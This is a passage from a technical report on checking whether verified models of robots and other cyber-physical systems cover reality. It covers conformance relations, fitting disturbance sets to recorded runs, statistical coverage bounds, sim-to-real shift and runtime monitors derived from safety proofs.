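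Progress in AI has made it easier to carry out one part of the proposal, proving that a system is safe in a given world model. Omohundro reported expert forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as a mathematician with a PhD by 2026, and AI systems have since passed that level. This progress does not show that the world model covers reality. Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the proposal, worked on the 2026 emergency braking study described earlier. The study's learned colour model of the camera is closest to level 1, and no proof connects it to the real camera.

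## Testing whether the model covers the real system

The racing car crashed because its behaviour went outside the reference model. No solver can rule this out in advance, because nobody has a complete formula for a real car in a real hallway. Engineers can only record what the system does and check whether the model could produce the same behaviour. The value of this check depends on what counts as the same behaviour and on how well the recorded runs represent later ones.

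### Three conformance relations

A conformance relation defines how a model must match a system for properties proved of the model to hold for the system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares three such relations. In each, the engineer gives the system and the model the same inputs and compares their outputs, which are the quantities that can be measured. Because the model contains unknown disturbances, it can produce many output sequences, or traces, from the same inputs. The table lists the relations from weakest to strongest.

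| Relation | What the model must be able to reproduce | What carries over to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output that the system can produce at each step, one step at a time | Proofs that an output is out of reach at a given step |
| Trace conformance | Every complete output trace, using one choice of disturbances for the whole run | Properties of whole output traces, such as "an alarm is always followed by braking" |
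| Simulation conformance | Every trace of states and outputs together | The same kinds of property for internal states |

Simulation conformance requires measuring the full state, which is easy when the "system" is itself a detailed simulator but often not when it is a physical machine.

Lützow and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two weaker relations with a pendulum at rest. A jolt moves it to an angle of either a or −a, and it is still there at the next step. The set of possible angles is {−a, a} at both steps, but the angle at the second step always equals the angle at the first. If someone recorded a followed by −a, a step-by-step check would accept the recording, although the model cannot produce it.

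Robotics researchers have often settled for the weakest relation. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) argues that matching every state is too restrictive when a robot has many states and only a few outputs matter. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) adds that sensor noise and arbitrary disturbances make the stronger relations hard to achieve.

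### Closeness is a different requirement

A model can also be close to a system without covering it. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) measure the distance between two output signals by an error in time, τ, and an error in value, ε. Roughly, every point on one signal must be within τ in time and ε in value of some point on the other. They chose a distance because industrial models are usually deterministic, so they produce one trace for each input and cannot contain the varied behaviour of a real machine.

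Allowing an error in time avoids exaggerating small delays. If a vehicle travels at 30 m/s and its real position lags 0.05 seconds behind the model, the two positions are always 1.5 metres apart. If the allowed error in time is τ = 0.05 seconds, the error in value is zero.

An UNSAT result for a close model does not carry over to the real system unless the query includes a margin. Suppose the delivery robot stays within 0.9 metres of the middle of the path in the model, and ε is 0.15 metres. The real robot can then be 1.05 metres from the middle, which is off the path. The time error does not matter here because a late robot passes through the same places, but it would matter if the robot had to avoid something that moves.

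Abbas and colleagues look for mismatches with an optimisation tool, S-TaLiRo, which searches for a starting state and an input signal that make the two systems diverge. This can prove that the systems are not close, but not that they are close. Abbas and colleagues describe the method as a best effort with probabilistic guarantees.

### What happens when a policy closes the loop

The definitions above compare the model and the system under a fixed sequence of inputs. But a policy chooses each action after seeing earlier outputs, and this feedback can cause step-by-step coverage to fail.

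Suppose that a system produces an output w, which is either −a or a, then receives an action u and produces a second output:

```
               First output     Second output
Model          w                w + u
Real system    w                −w + u
```

For any fixed u, the second output is either u − a or u + a in both cases. The model is therefore reachset-conformant, and no test with actions fixed in advance will produce an output outside its sets.

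Suppose the policy chooses the opposite of the first output, so that u = −w. The model's second output is always 0, while the real one is −2w. If a is 0.6 metres and the edge of the path is one metre from the middle, the solver returns UNSAT, but the real system ends up 1.2 metres from the middle every time.

Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call reachset conformance necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. The example shows that this claim holds only for inputs that do not depend on the outputs. The model in the example has the right set of values at each step but the wrong link between steps, and the policy's action depends on that link.

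A trace conformance test exposes the error without any policy. With u = 0, the real system can output a followed by −a, but the model cannot. To pass the test, the model needs a separate unknown for each step, so that the second output is w₂ + u, where w₂ is also −a or a. With the policy in the loop, the second output is then −2a, 0 or 2a, which covers the real system.

Trace conformance is always enough. For any run of the real system under the policy, a conforming model can produce exactly the same outputs when given the same actions. Since the policy sees the same outputs, it chooses the same actions, so the run is also possible in the query. If the run were bad, a correct solver would have returned SAT.

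This argument holds only if the outputs include everything the policy observes and everything used to define a bad state. The relation must also hold for every sequence of actions the policy could choose, not only for those in the test data.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by testing the closed loop itself. They run the deployed policy on the real machine and compare the outputs with the sets computed for the model and policy together. In the example, the first test would produce an output of 1.2 metres, while the computed set contains only 0. Step-by-step coverage is enough to rule out bad outputs here because the system under test already includes the feedback. Tang and Althoff do something similar with a model that includes the robot's built-in motion controller and takes planned trajectories as inputs. However, the evidence from these closed-loop tests applies to only one policy,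 so engineers must repeat them after retraining it.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that connecting reachset-conformant parts in a feedback loop preserves conformance. This seems to contradict the counterexample, but the proof passes a set of values from one part to the next at each step. In the example, the policy would pass on the set {−a, a} for u without recording which w led to which u. The model's second output would then be −2a, 0 or 2a, so the model would cover the real system.

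The theorem therefore suits tools that pass sets between separate parts, but these tools are less precise. One such analysis earlier in this report placed the delivery robot up to 1.15 metres from the middle, when its true limit was 0.65 metres. An unrolled query is more precise because it keeps the link between observation and action, but keeping that link also means it needs the stronger relation.

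### Fitting disturbance sets to recorded runs

Engineers can build a conformant model by keeping their equations of motion and widening the disturbance sets until the model covers every recorded run. Lützow and Althoff showed how to build reachset-conformant models when the equations are known, when some constants in them are unknown, and when there are no equations to start from. ConfID, a later method by Lützow and colleagues, starts from known equations and handles all three conformance relations.

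The user supplies a nominal model and a list of ways in which reality might deviate from it. For a pendulum, these could be an extra torque, a jolt to the angle and a sensor error. Each deviation i gets a scaling factor αᵢ, which is the largest size it may have. ConfID then solves a linear program:

```
minimise     γ₁α₁ + γ₂α₂ + …
subject to   for every recorded run, some deviations of size
             at most α₁, α₂, … reproduce the measurements
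```

The weight γᵢ measures how much deviation i widens the model's reachable sets, so the program searches for the tightest sets that still cover the data. To keep the constraints linear, ConfID replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation around the planned trajectory. It then adds the approximation error as another disturbance, so that the original nonlinear model also covers the data.

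The choice of conformance relation changes only the constraints. Suppose the delivery robot starts in the middle with its policy switched off, and its next two positions are 0.3 and −0.1 metres. Trace conformance requires a single sequence of pushes that produces both positions. The pushes were 0.3 and −0.4, so the limit W must be at least 0.4. Reachset conformance allows a different sequence for each position. A push of 0.3 produces the first position and two pushes of −0.05 produce the second, so a limit of 0.3 is enough, even though the robot received a push of −0.4. Simulation conformance restarts the model from each measured state and here also gives a limit of 0.4.

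Lützow and colleagues tested ConfID on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the model assumed. They fitted the model to 200 runs, checked it on 100 new ones, and repeated this 50 times. The table shows the average share of new runs that each model covered.

| Model fitted for | Covered step by step | Covered as whole traces | Covered with states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 99% | 0% | 0% |
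| Trace conformance | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The model fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new traces. On a simulated quadrotor, the sets for trace conformance were only 1% wider than those for reachset conformance, while simulation conformance made them 67% wider. The linear program for trace conformance was also faster to solve because it has fewer variables. For 20-step quadrotor runs, it took about 5 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for reachset conformance. There is therefore little reason to choose reachset conformance, the weaker relation, when a policy will close the loop.

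The quadrotor results also show why the approximation error matters. Without the added disturbance, the simulation-conformant model covered about 90% of runs when disturbances were small and 70% when they were 16 times larger. With it, the model covered every training run and about 96% of new ones, but its sets were 7% to 30% wider.

The third test used measurements from a KUKA KR300, an industrial robot arm with six joints. Each run was a half-second window from a recorded motion. The model fitted for reachset conformance covered about 98% of new windows, and the sets for trace conformance were the same size. However, the new windows came from the same 34 motions as the training windows, so the figure is weak evidence that the model would cover a new motion. For simulation conformance, the bound on the approximation error grew very large over several steps, because friction changes abruptly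 when a joint is almost still.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose each run independently has a probability p of falling outside the model. The probability that n runs all stay inside is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.049 for p = 0.01 and n = 300. If 300 runs all stay inside the model, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most about 1%. In general, if n runs all stay inside, the 95% upper limit on p is close to 3/n.

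This calculation assumes that the model was complete before the test. If the same runs determine the disturbance sets, the model covers them automatically, and the bound must allow for that. Lützow and colleagues do so with scenario theory, a branch of statistics for optimisation problems built from random samples. With d scaling factors and n independent runs, the average probability of covering a new run is at least

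1 − d/(n + 1)

A second formula gives a bound at a chosen confidence level. With one scaling factor, it matches the elementary result, so 300 runs leave up to about 1% uncovered at 95% confidence. With five factors, the same number of runs leaves up to about 3% uncovered. Confidence rises quickly with more runs. With five factors and 500 runs, coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 99.9999%.

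If the solver has also returned UNSAT for the fitted model, every covered run is safe, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most the share of runs the model does not cover. This bound applies only to runs of the tested length. A trip made up of ten such runs, each with a 1% chance of falling outside the model, could fall outside it with a probability of up to 10%. The test runs must also be independent, and 300 segments cut from one windy afternoon are not, because they share the same weather.

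### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a similar bound by ranking past runs. Suppose engineers record the largest push in each of 99 runs and set W to the 95th smallest. If the old runs and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, then the next run's largest push is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore stays within W with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution of pushes. The guarantee applies to the whole run because engineers record one value per run rather than one per step.

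Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with two methods that use conformal calibration. On the quadrotor, ConfID covered at least 90% of new runs in all 50 repetitions, while one alternative missed that level in up to 12 repetitions and the other in up to 16. The alternatives set their final scale using only 12 of the 200 runs, the fewest that gave the same average guarantee as ConfID. Using more runs for calibration would probably have made them more consistent.

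Exchangeability fails when the calibration data come from a simulator and the new data come from the real world. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured the effect on a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. They calibrated it on synthetic images to return a region containing the true answer 90% of the time. On photographs of a physical mock-up, the region contained the true answer 80.4% of the time in diffuse light and 66.0% under a direct lamp. With a 70% target, coverage fell to 10.4% and 1.5%, respectively.

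Many of these failures came without warning. At the 90% setting, the region looked plausible but excluded the true value for 8.0% of the diffuse-light photographs and 18.1% of the direct-lamp ones. A query that used these regions as its perception error set would have left out those errors.

Chenni and colleagues then used an image-translation network to make the synthetic images look like the photographs, and calibrated on the translated images. Coverage at the 90% setting rose to between 92% and 94%, and unflagged failures fell to about 3%. This is an empirical result. In theory, the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the error distributions on translated and real images, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Calculating this distance requires labelled real images, and synthetic images are used because those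 are lacking.

### Simulation-gap functions

A model's error may depend on where the system is and what it is doing. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, describe this error with a function γ(x, u) of the state and action. If f is the simple model and F is a random simulator, then for each state variable

|average of F(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

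To find γ, they cover the state space with a grid, run the simulator 1,000 times for each grid point and action, and fit a function that lies above the measured gaps. They then add a margin for the states between grid points. The method assumes that the variance of the simulator's randomness has a known limit and that small changes of state cause limited changes in the result. In the experiments, they estimated both limits from data.

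In their main test, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on their earlier method, which assumes a simulator without randomness, crashed in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. A controller based on the new function had no crashes in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

However, the bound covers only the average, so it cannot serve as a disturbance set. If every push on the delivery robot is either −0.6 or 0.6 metres with equal chance, the average push is zero and γ can be zero too. Yet these pushes took the robot off the path in a quarter of two-step runs. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the expected trajectory and leave individual trajectories for future work. Their stated confidence of 95.95% is also weaker than it looks, because the proof bounds the sampling error for one state and action at a time, while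 the controller relies on all of them together. Finally, they compare a model with a simulator, which tests the second premise of the safety argument but not how closely the simulator matches the real robot.

### New policies and new sites

The data that engineers collect depends partly on the policy. Suppose the ground is level within 0.7 metres of the middle of the delivery robot's path and slopes beyond that. Pushes reach 0.3 metres on the level ground and 0.6 metres on the slope. Under the original policy, x' = 0.5x + w, a robot that starts within 0.5 metres of the middle always stays less than 0.6 metres from it. The robot never reaches the slope, so even a million runs would show no push above 0.3 metres.

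Engineers then install a policy that corrects half as much, giving x' = 0.75x + w. With W = 0.3, the solver finds that the robot stays within 0.91 metres of the middle for three steps. In reality, two pushes of 0.3 can take it to about 0.81 metres, where the ground slopes. A push of 0.6 then takes it to 1.20 metres, off the path. The old data were accurate, but they came from a part of the path that the robot can leave under the new policy.

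Statistical guarantees do not remove this problem. ConfID's bounds require the recorded runs to come from the same distribution as later ones, and Lützow and colleagues state that the bounds do not hold under changed operating conditions. Engineers can vary the actions during data collection, as Tang and Althoff did by driving two robots into a rigid surface at seven different speeds, but the guarantee then applies to the mix of conditions in the tests, which may differ from the mix in use. In their brake-system study, Lützow and colleagues recommend widening the disturbance sets as soon as a component changes and tightening them again once new measurements are available, but someone still has to judge how much widening is enough.

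### Do simulated verdicts survive deployment?

Instead of comparing trajectories, engineers can compare verdicts by measuring how often the real system succeeds when the simulator reports success. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that control smart homes. It runs the same task in a simulator and in a real home, then applies the same definition of success to both. The method uses a camera or other instrument to judge the real outcome only after that instrument has been shown to distinguish success from failure. Otherwise, it records no verdict.

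In all 240 trials of a command to switch a light on or off, the simulator reported success. In the home, the result depended on what counted as success.

| Definition of success | Failures in 240 real trials |
|---|---|
| The software reports the command as complete at the time of the check | 240 |
| The software reports the correct state of the light | 20 |
| A camera sees the correct state of the light | 42 |
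| The light is in the correct state after it settles | 0 |

The camera's 42 failures all occurred when a light was switched off and checked no later than 0.25 seconds after the command. The simulator left out the short time a real light takes to go dark. A formal proof based on that simulator would have had the same fault, however many steps it covered. A sound query would let the light stay on for an unknown time up to a justified limit, as with the late brakes described earlier.

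A second simulator did not help. It left out the same delay as the first, so their results matched in every case that both could evaluate. It could not represent checks after 0.05 seconds, so it produced no result for a quarter of the replayed trials. Requiring success in both simulators lowered the rate of false passes detected by the camera from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only by dropping those trials.

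Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict false passes. They estimated failure rates from earlier trials and fixed the predictions before testing them on a lamp controlled by a door sensor. In this test, the passes came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices. The predictions were better than a simple baseline in all 11 sessions, but a plain table of each device's measured delays did better than the predictions in seven of the eight sessions in the later group.

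Two hundred trials at two other sites, an office and a second home, produced no false passes by any definition the instruments could check. The cameras there could not time events within a second, so they could have missed brief failures like those seen in the first home. The software's reports were reliable because the relays at both sites confirm a change before the software records it. In the second home, Zhan and colleagues also found a device whose reported state changed 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device did.

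## Checking the model while the system runs

Conformance tests before deployment cover only the conditions that engineers happened to record. A deployed system can keep testing the encoded environment against each step it records. Each test takes almost no computation because the action and the states before and after it are already known, so a solver doesn't have to search for them.

For the delivery robot, the only unknown is the push, w = x' − x − 0.5u. Suppose the proof assumes pushes of up to 0.4 metres, and the robot moves from 0.2 to 0.6 metres after choosing u = −0.2. The push was 0.5 metres, so the step fails the test. An enclosure can be checked the same way. If the pendulum starts at rest at θ = 0.5 with no torque and its next angular velocity is 0.12, then v, the stand-in for sin θ, must have been 0.6, which is outside the allowed range of 0.428 to 0.510.

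The proof covers a run so far if the run began in an allowed state, the policy acted as in the query, and every step passed the test. This holds even if the environment could also do things that the model leaves out. If a step fails the test, the proof no longer applies to the run, but the system is not necessarily in danger. The robot at 0.6 metres, for example, is still well inside the path.

The constraints need enough slack for real measurements. The pendulum's other equation, θ' = θ + 0.1ω, has no remainder term, so a real pendulum would fail the test at almost every step. A proof with a horizon of k steps stops applying after k steps, unless the system is then back in one of the query's initial states.

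### Deriving a monitor from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generates such tests automatically, together with a proof that each test is correct. It represents the model as a program α that can contain differential equations. In its logic, [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run. A safety proof establishes a statement of the form [α]φ, but a monitor needs the form ⟨α⟩φ because it checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones.

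Their example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least every ε seconds, a controller chooses a flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε, so the level cannot pass m before the next decision. The monitor starts as the formula

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

where a plus sign marks a new reading and t is the time since the last decision. A theorem prover then removes the program piece by piece. It replaces the choice of flow with its limits and the differential equation with its solution, x + ft. Whatever it cannot prove in advance becomes the monitor:

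```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
x ≥ 0,   x⁺ ≥ 0,   0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

The computation needed to evaluate these conditions grows only linearly with their length. Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic, so rounding errors can cause false alarms but not missed violations.

If the system starts in an allowed state and every pair of consecutive readings passes the check, the current state is provably safe. This result is modest by itself, since a sensor could show directly whether the tank has overflowed. A more useful result is that the current state also still satisfies the invariant from the safety proof, so the verified controller can keep the tank safe from then on, as long as the water continues to behave as modelled.

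This first test is the model monitor. ModelPlex also produces a controller monitor, which checks each action before it takes effect and replaces a forbidden action with a safe one. The policy can then be an unverified neural network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes this use for highway driving.

A third test, the prediction monitor, allows for a bounded departure from the model during the next control cycle. Suppose m = 1, the level is 0.8 and decisions are two seconds apart. Under the model, an inflow of 0.1 is allowed, but an unmodelled extra inflow of 0.05 would raise the level to 1.1 before the next check. A prediction monitor that allows for this disturbance limits the chosen inflow to 0.05.

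In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, a disturbance of this size began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The tank still had room, so the fail-safe action kept it from overflowing. The controller monitor did not react, because the controller was working correctly.

The software that runs these tests must also be correct. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) compile verified models and monitors into verified executable programs, which they tested on commodity robots. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment fits the model, and the monitors check this at runtime.

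### Learning inside and outside the model

An alarm can also change which actions a learning agent may try. Fulton and Platzer (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, 2018) restrict the agent to verified actions as long as the last step fits the model, and let it choose any action after a step that does not fit. They prove that the agent stays safe, even during training, if the model is accurate.

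The first experiment tested this on a simulated car that follows another. In the verified model, the follower may always open the gap, but may close it only if it could still avoid a collision after one more control cycle. In a second experiment, a fault moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. The table shows how the learned policies performed from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

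| Environment | Monitors | Crashes | Falls behind | Keeps a good distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With faults | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With faults | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all crashes, but the follower lost the leading car from 96% of the starting states. The policy without monitors is also a weak baseline, since it crashed from 82% of those states even when there were no faults.

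The safety theorem does not cover the runs with faults. Fulton and Platzer argue that a violation justifies unverified actions because the model that ruled them out is wrong. But the violation is no evidence that those actions are safer. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model. With a fault probability of 50%, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34. A follow-up by Fulton et al. (2019), *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, introduces ways to update the model while preserving its safety proof.

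### Assumptions that one step cannot refute

Some assumptions cannot be checked from two consecutive states alone. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates according to the logic of the proof. If a proof needs two assumptions that hold with probabilities 0.95 and 0.9, the probability that both hold is at least 0.85, whether or not they are independent. In two case studies, the combined estimates were better calibrated than the separate ones and predicted safety violations.

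Probabilistic models have a similar problem, because one unlikely gust does not show that the assumed distribution is wrong. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, collect evidence over many steps by betting against the model. In their example, a robot moves left or right along a row of cells, and the model gives each move a 65% to 85% chance of success. A wind missing from the model raises the chance to 95% for moves right and lowers it to 55% for moves left.

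The monitor starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.1 after each successful move to the right and by 0.4 after each failed one. Under any probability that the model allows, the expected factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. The stake is therefore a supermartingale, like the gambler's money in the earlier example, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over a run of any length.

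In the real wind, the stake typically takes about 67 moves to the right to reach 20. A poor choice of evidence could prevent the alarm from ever sounding. For example, if the robot moves equally often in both directions and the monitor ignores direction, the overall success rate is 75%, in the middle of the predicted range. Kurečka and colleagues' method can take direction into account. In tests on 925 cases from 23 environments, it detected mismatches faster than earlier monitors and missed fewer of them. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so there is no limit on how late a true alarm can be.

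The monitor in *Predictive Varanus* (2026) compares each observed event with a model of the permitted event sequences, and passes only consistent events to a component that predicts later violations. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies a certificate only over a short horizon ahead of the current state, instead of everywhere in advance. The runtime shield in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) checks whether the current state lies in a region where the policy is certified. This check does not test the environment model, since a robot can skid on ice while still inside the certified region.

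### Noisy readings

A monitor receives measurements, which may differ from the true state. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, therefore check whether any values close to the readings could be true values that fit the model. Even if some do, the actual values may be different, so the controller has to choose actions that are safe for every value within the sensor's error.

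In their example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft with an error of up to 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can differ by 0.2, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings misses a gradual change. After n steps, the true value can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2 × 0.1 × (n + 1). For ten steps this is 2.2, more than four times the other aircraft's speed of 0.5.

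Keeping a running range of possible speeds catches the drift sooner. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. Each differs from the one before by less than 0.2, so all pass the simple test. But the first two together imply a speed between 0.5 and 0.6, and the third implies at least 0.65. No constant speed fits all three, so the monitor raises an alarm.

This method assumes that the sensor never exceeds its stated error. The racing car's LiDAR violated an assumption like this whenever a ray failed to detect a shiny wall. Camera input is even harder to check because the monitor must first turn the image into a state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if this translation is correct. If the same vision network feeds both the policy and the monitor, one error can make the policy act wrongly and hide the violation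 from the monitor.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A model monitor detects a violation only after it has happened, whereas a controller monitor can stop a bad action before it has any effect. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 theorem on recovering from model violations requires the fallback controller to act from the start of the violation, which is before the monitor can detect it. The theorem also assumes that the system follows the modelled motion once the fallback takes over. A guarantee after a real violation therefore also needs a limit on how far reality can depart from the model and a proof that the fallback works within that limit.

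Suppose the delivery robot locks itself to the ground whenever it measures a push above 0.4 metres. Until the first such push, it stays within 0.8 metres of the middle of the path. A push of 0.6 metres can take it to at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 1 metre from the middle, which is still on the path. The robot is safe if the lock holds before the next push, but if the lock takes one step longer, a second push can move the robot to 1.1 metres.

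Without the lock, the robot is safe indefinitely only for pushes of up to 0.5 metres. Monitoring raises this limit to 0.6 metres, but the claim becomes that the robot is safe until an alarm, and that the alarm comes in time if no push exceeds 0.6 metres and the lock holds before the next push. Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.3 metres would allow pushes of up to 0.7 metres, but the robot would stop for every gust above 0.3 metres.

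Even an immediate alarm can be too late. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its proof assumes that the brakes can always slow it by at least 6 m/s². It needs 33 metres to stop, so the policy starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle. On wet leaves, the brakes manage only 4 m/s². The monitor detects this after 0.1 seconds, when 38 metres remain, but the car needs 48 metres to stop. The monitor could not have detected the problem earlier because the car had not yet braked on the leaves.

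The fallback does not help here because it relies on the same brakes. Fallbacks can also share a wrong model with the policy. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) replaces a neural policy's unsafe actions with those of a simpler backup controller, and verifies that controller on equations learned from data. It allows for model error up to the largest found in the data. If the error in the real environment is larger, the proof for the backup controller and the check on the policy fail at the same time.

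*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a method by Musau and colleagues that computes reachable sets during operation and switches to a safety controller when it predicts danger. This can give an earlier warning, but the prediction still depends on a model of the motion. The survey also covers FORTRESS, which uses foundation models to generate fallbacks. FORTRESS counts a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure, so this test gives no protection against failures nobody has seen.

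Mitsch (2024), in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, suggests recording how close the controller comes to its safety limits in simulation and comparing this with the margins in operation. If the margins shrink, engineers could intervene before any step fails the test. For the delivery robot, this might reveal wind that strengthens gradually, but not a sudden push of 0.7 metres. That push could take the robot from 0.8 to 1.1 metres, and the alarm would come when it was already off the path.
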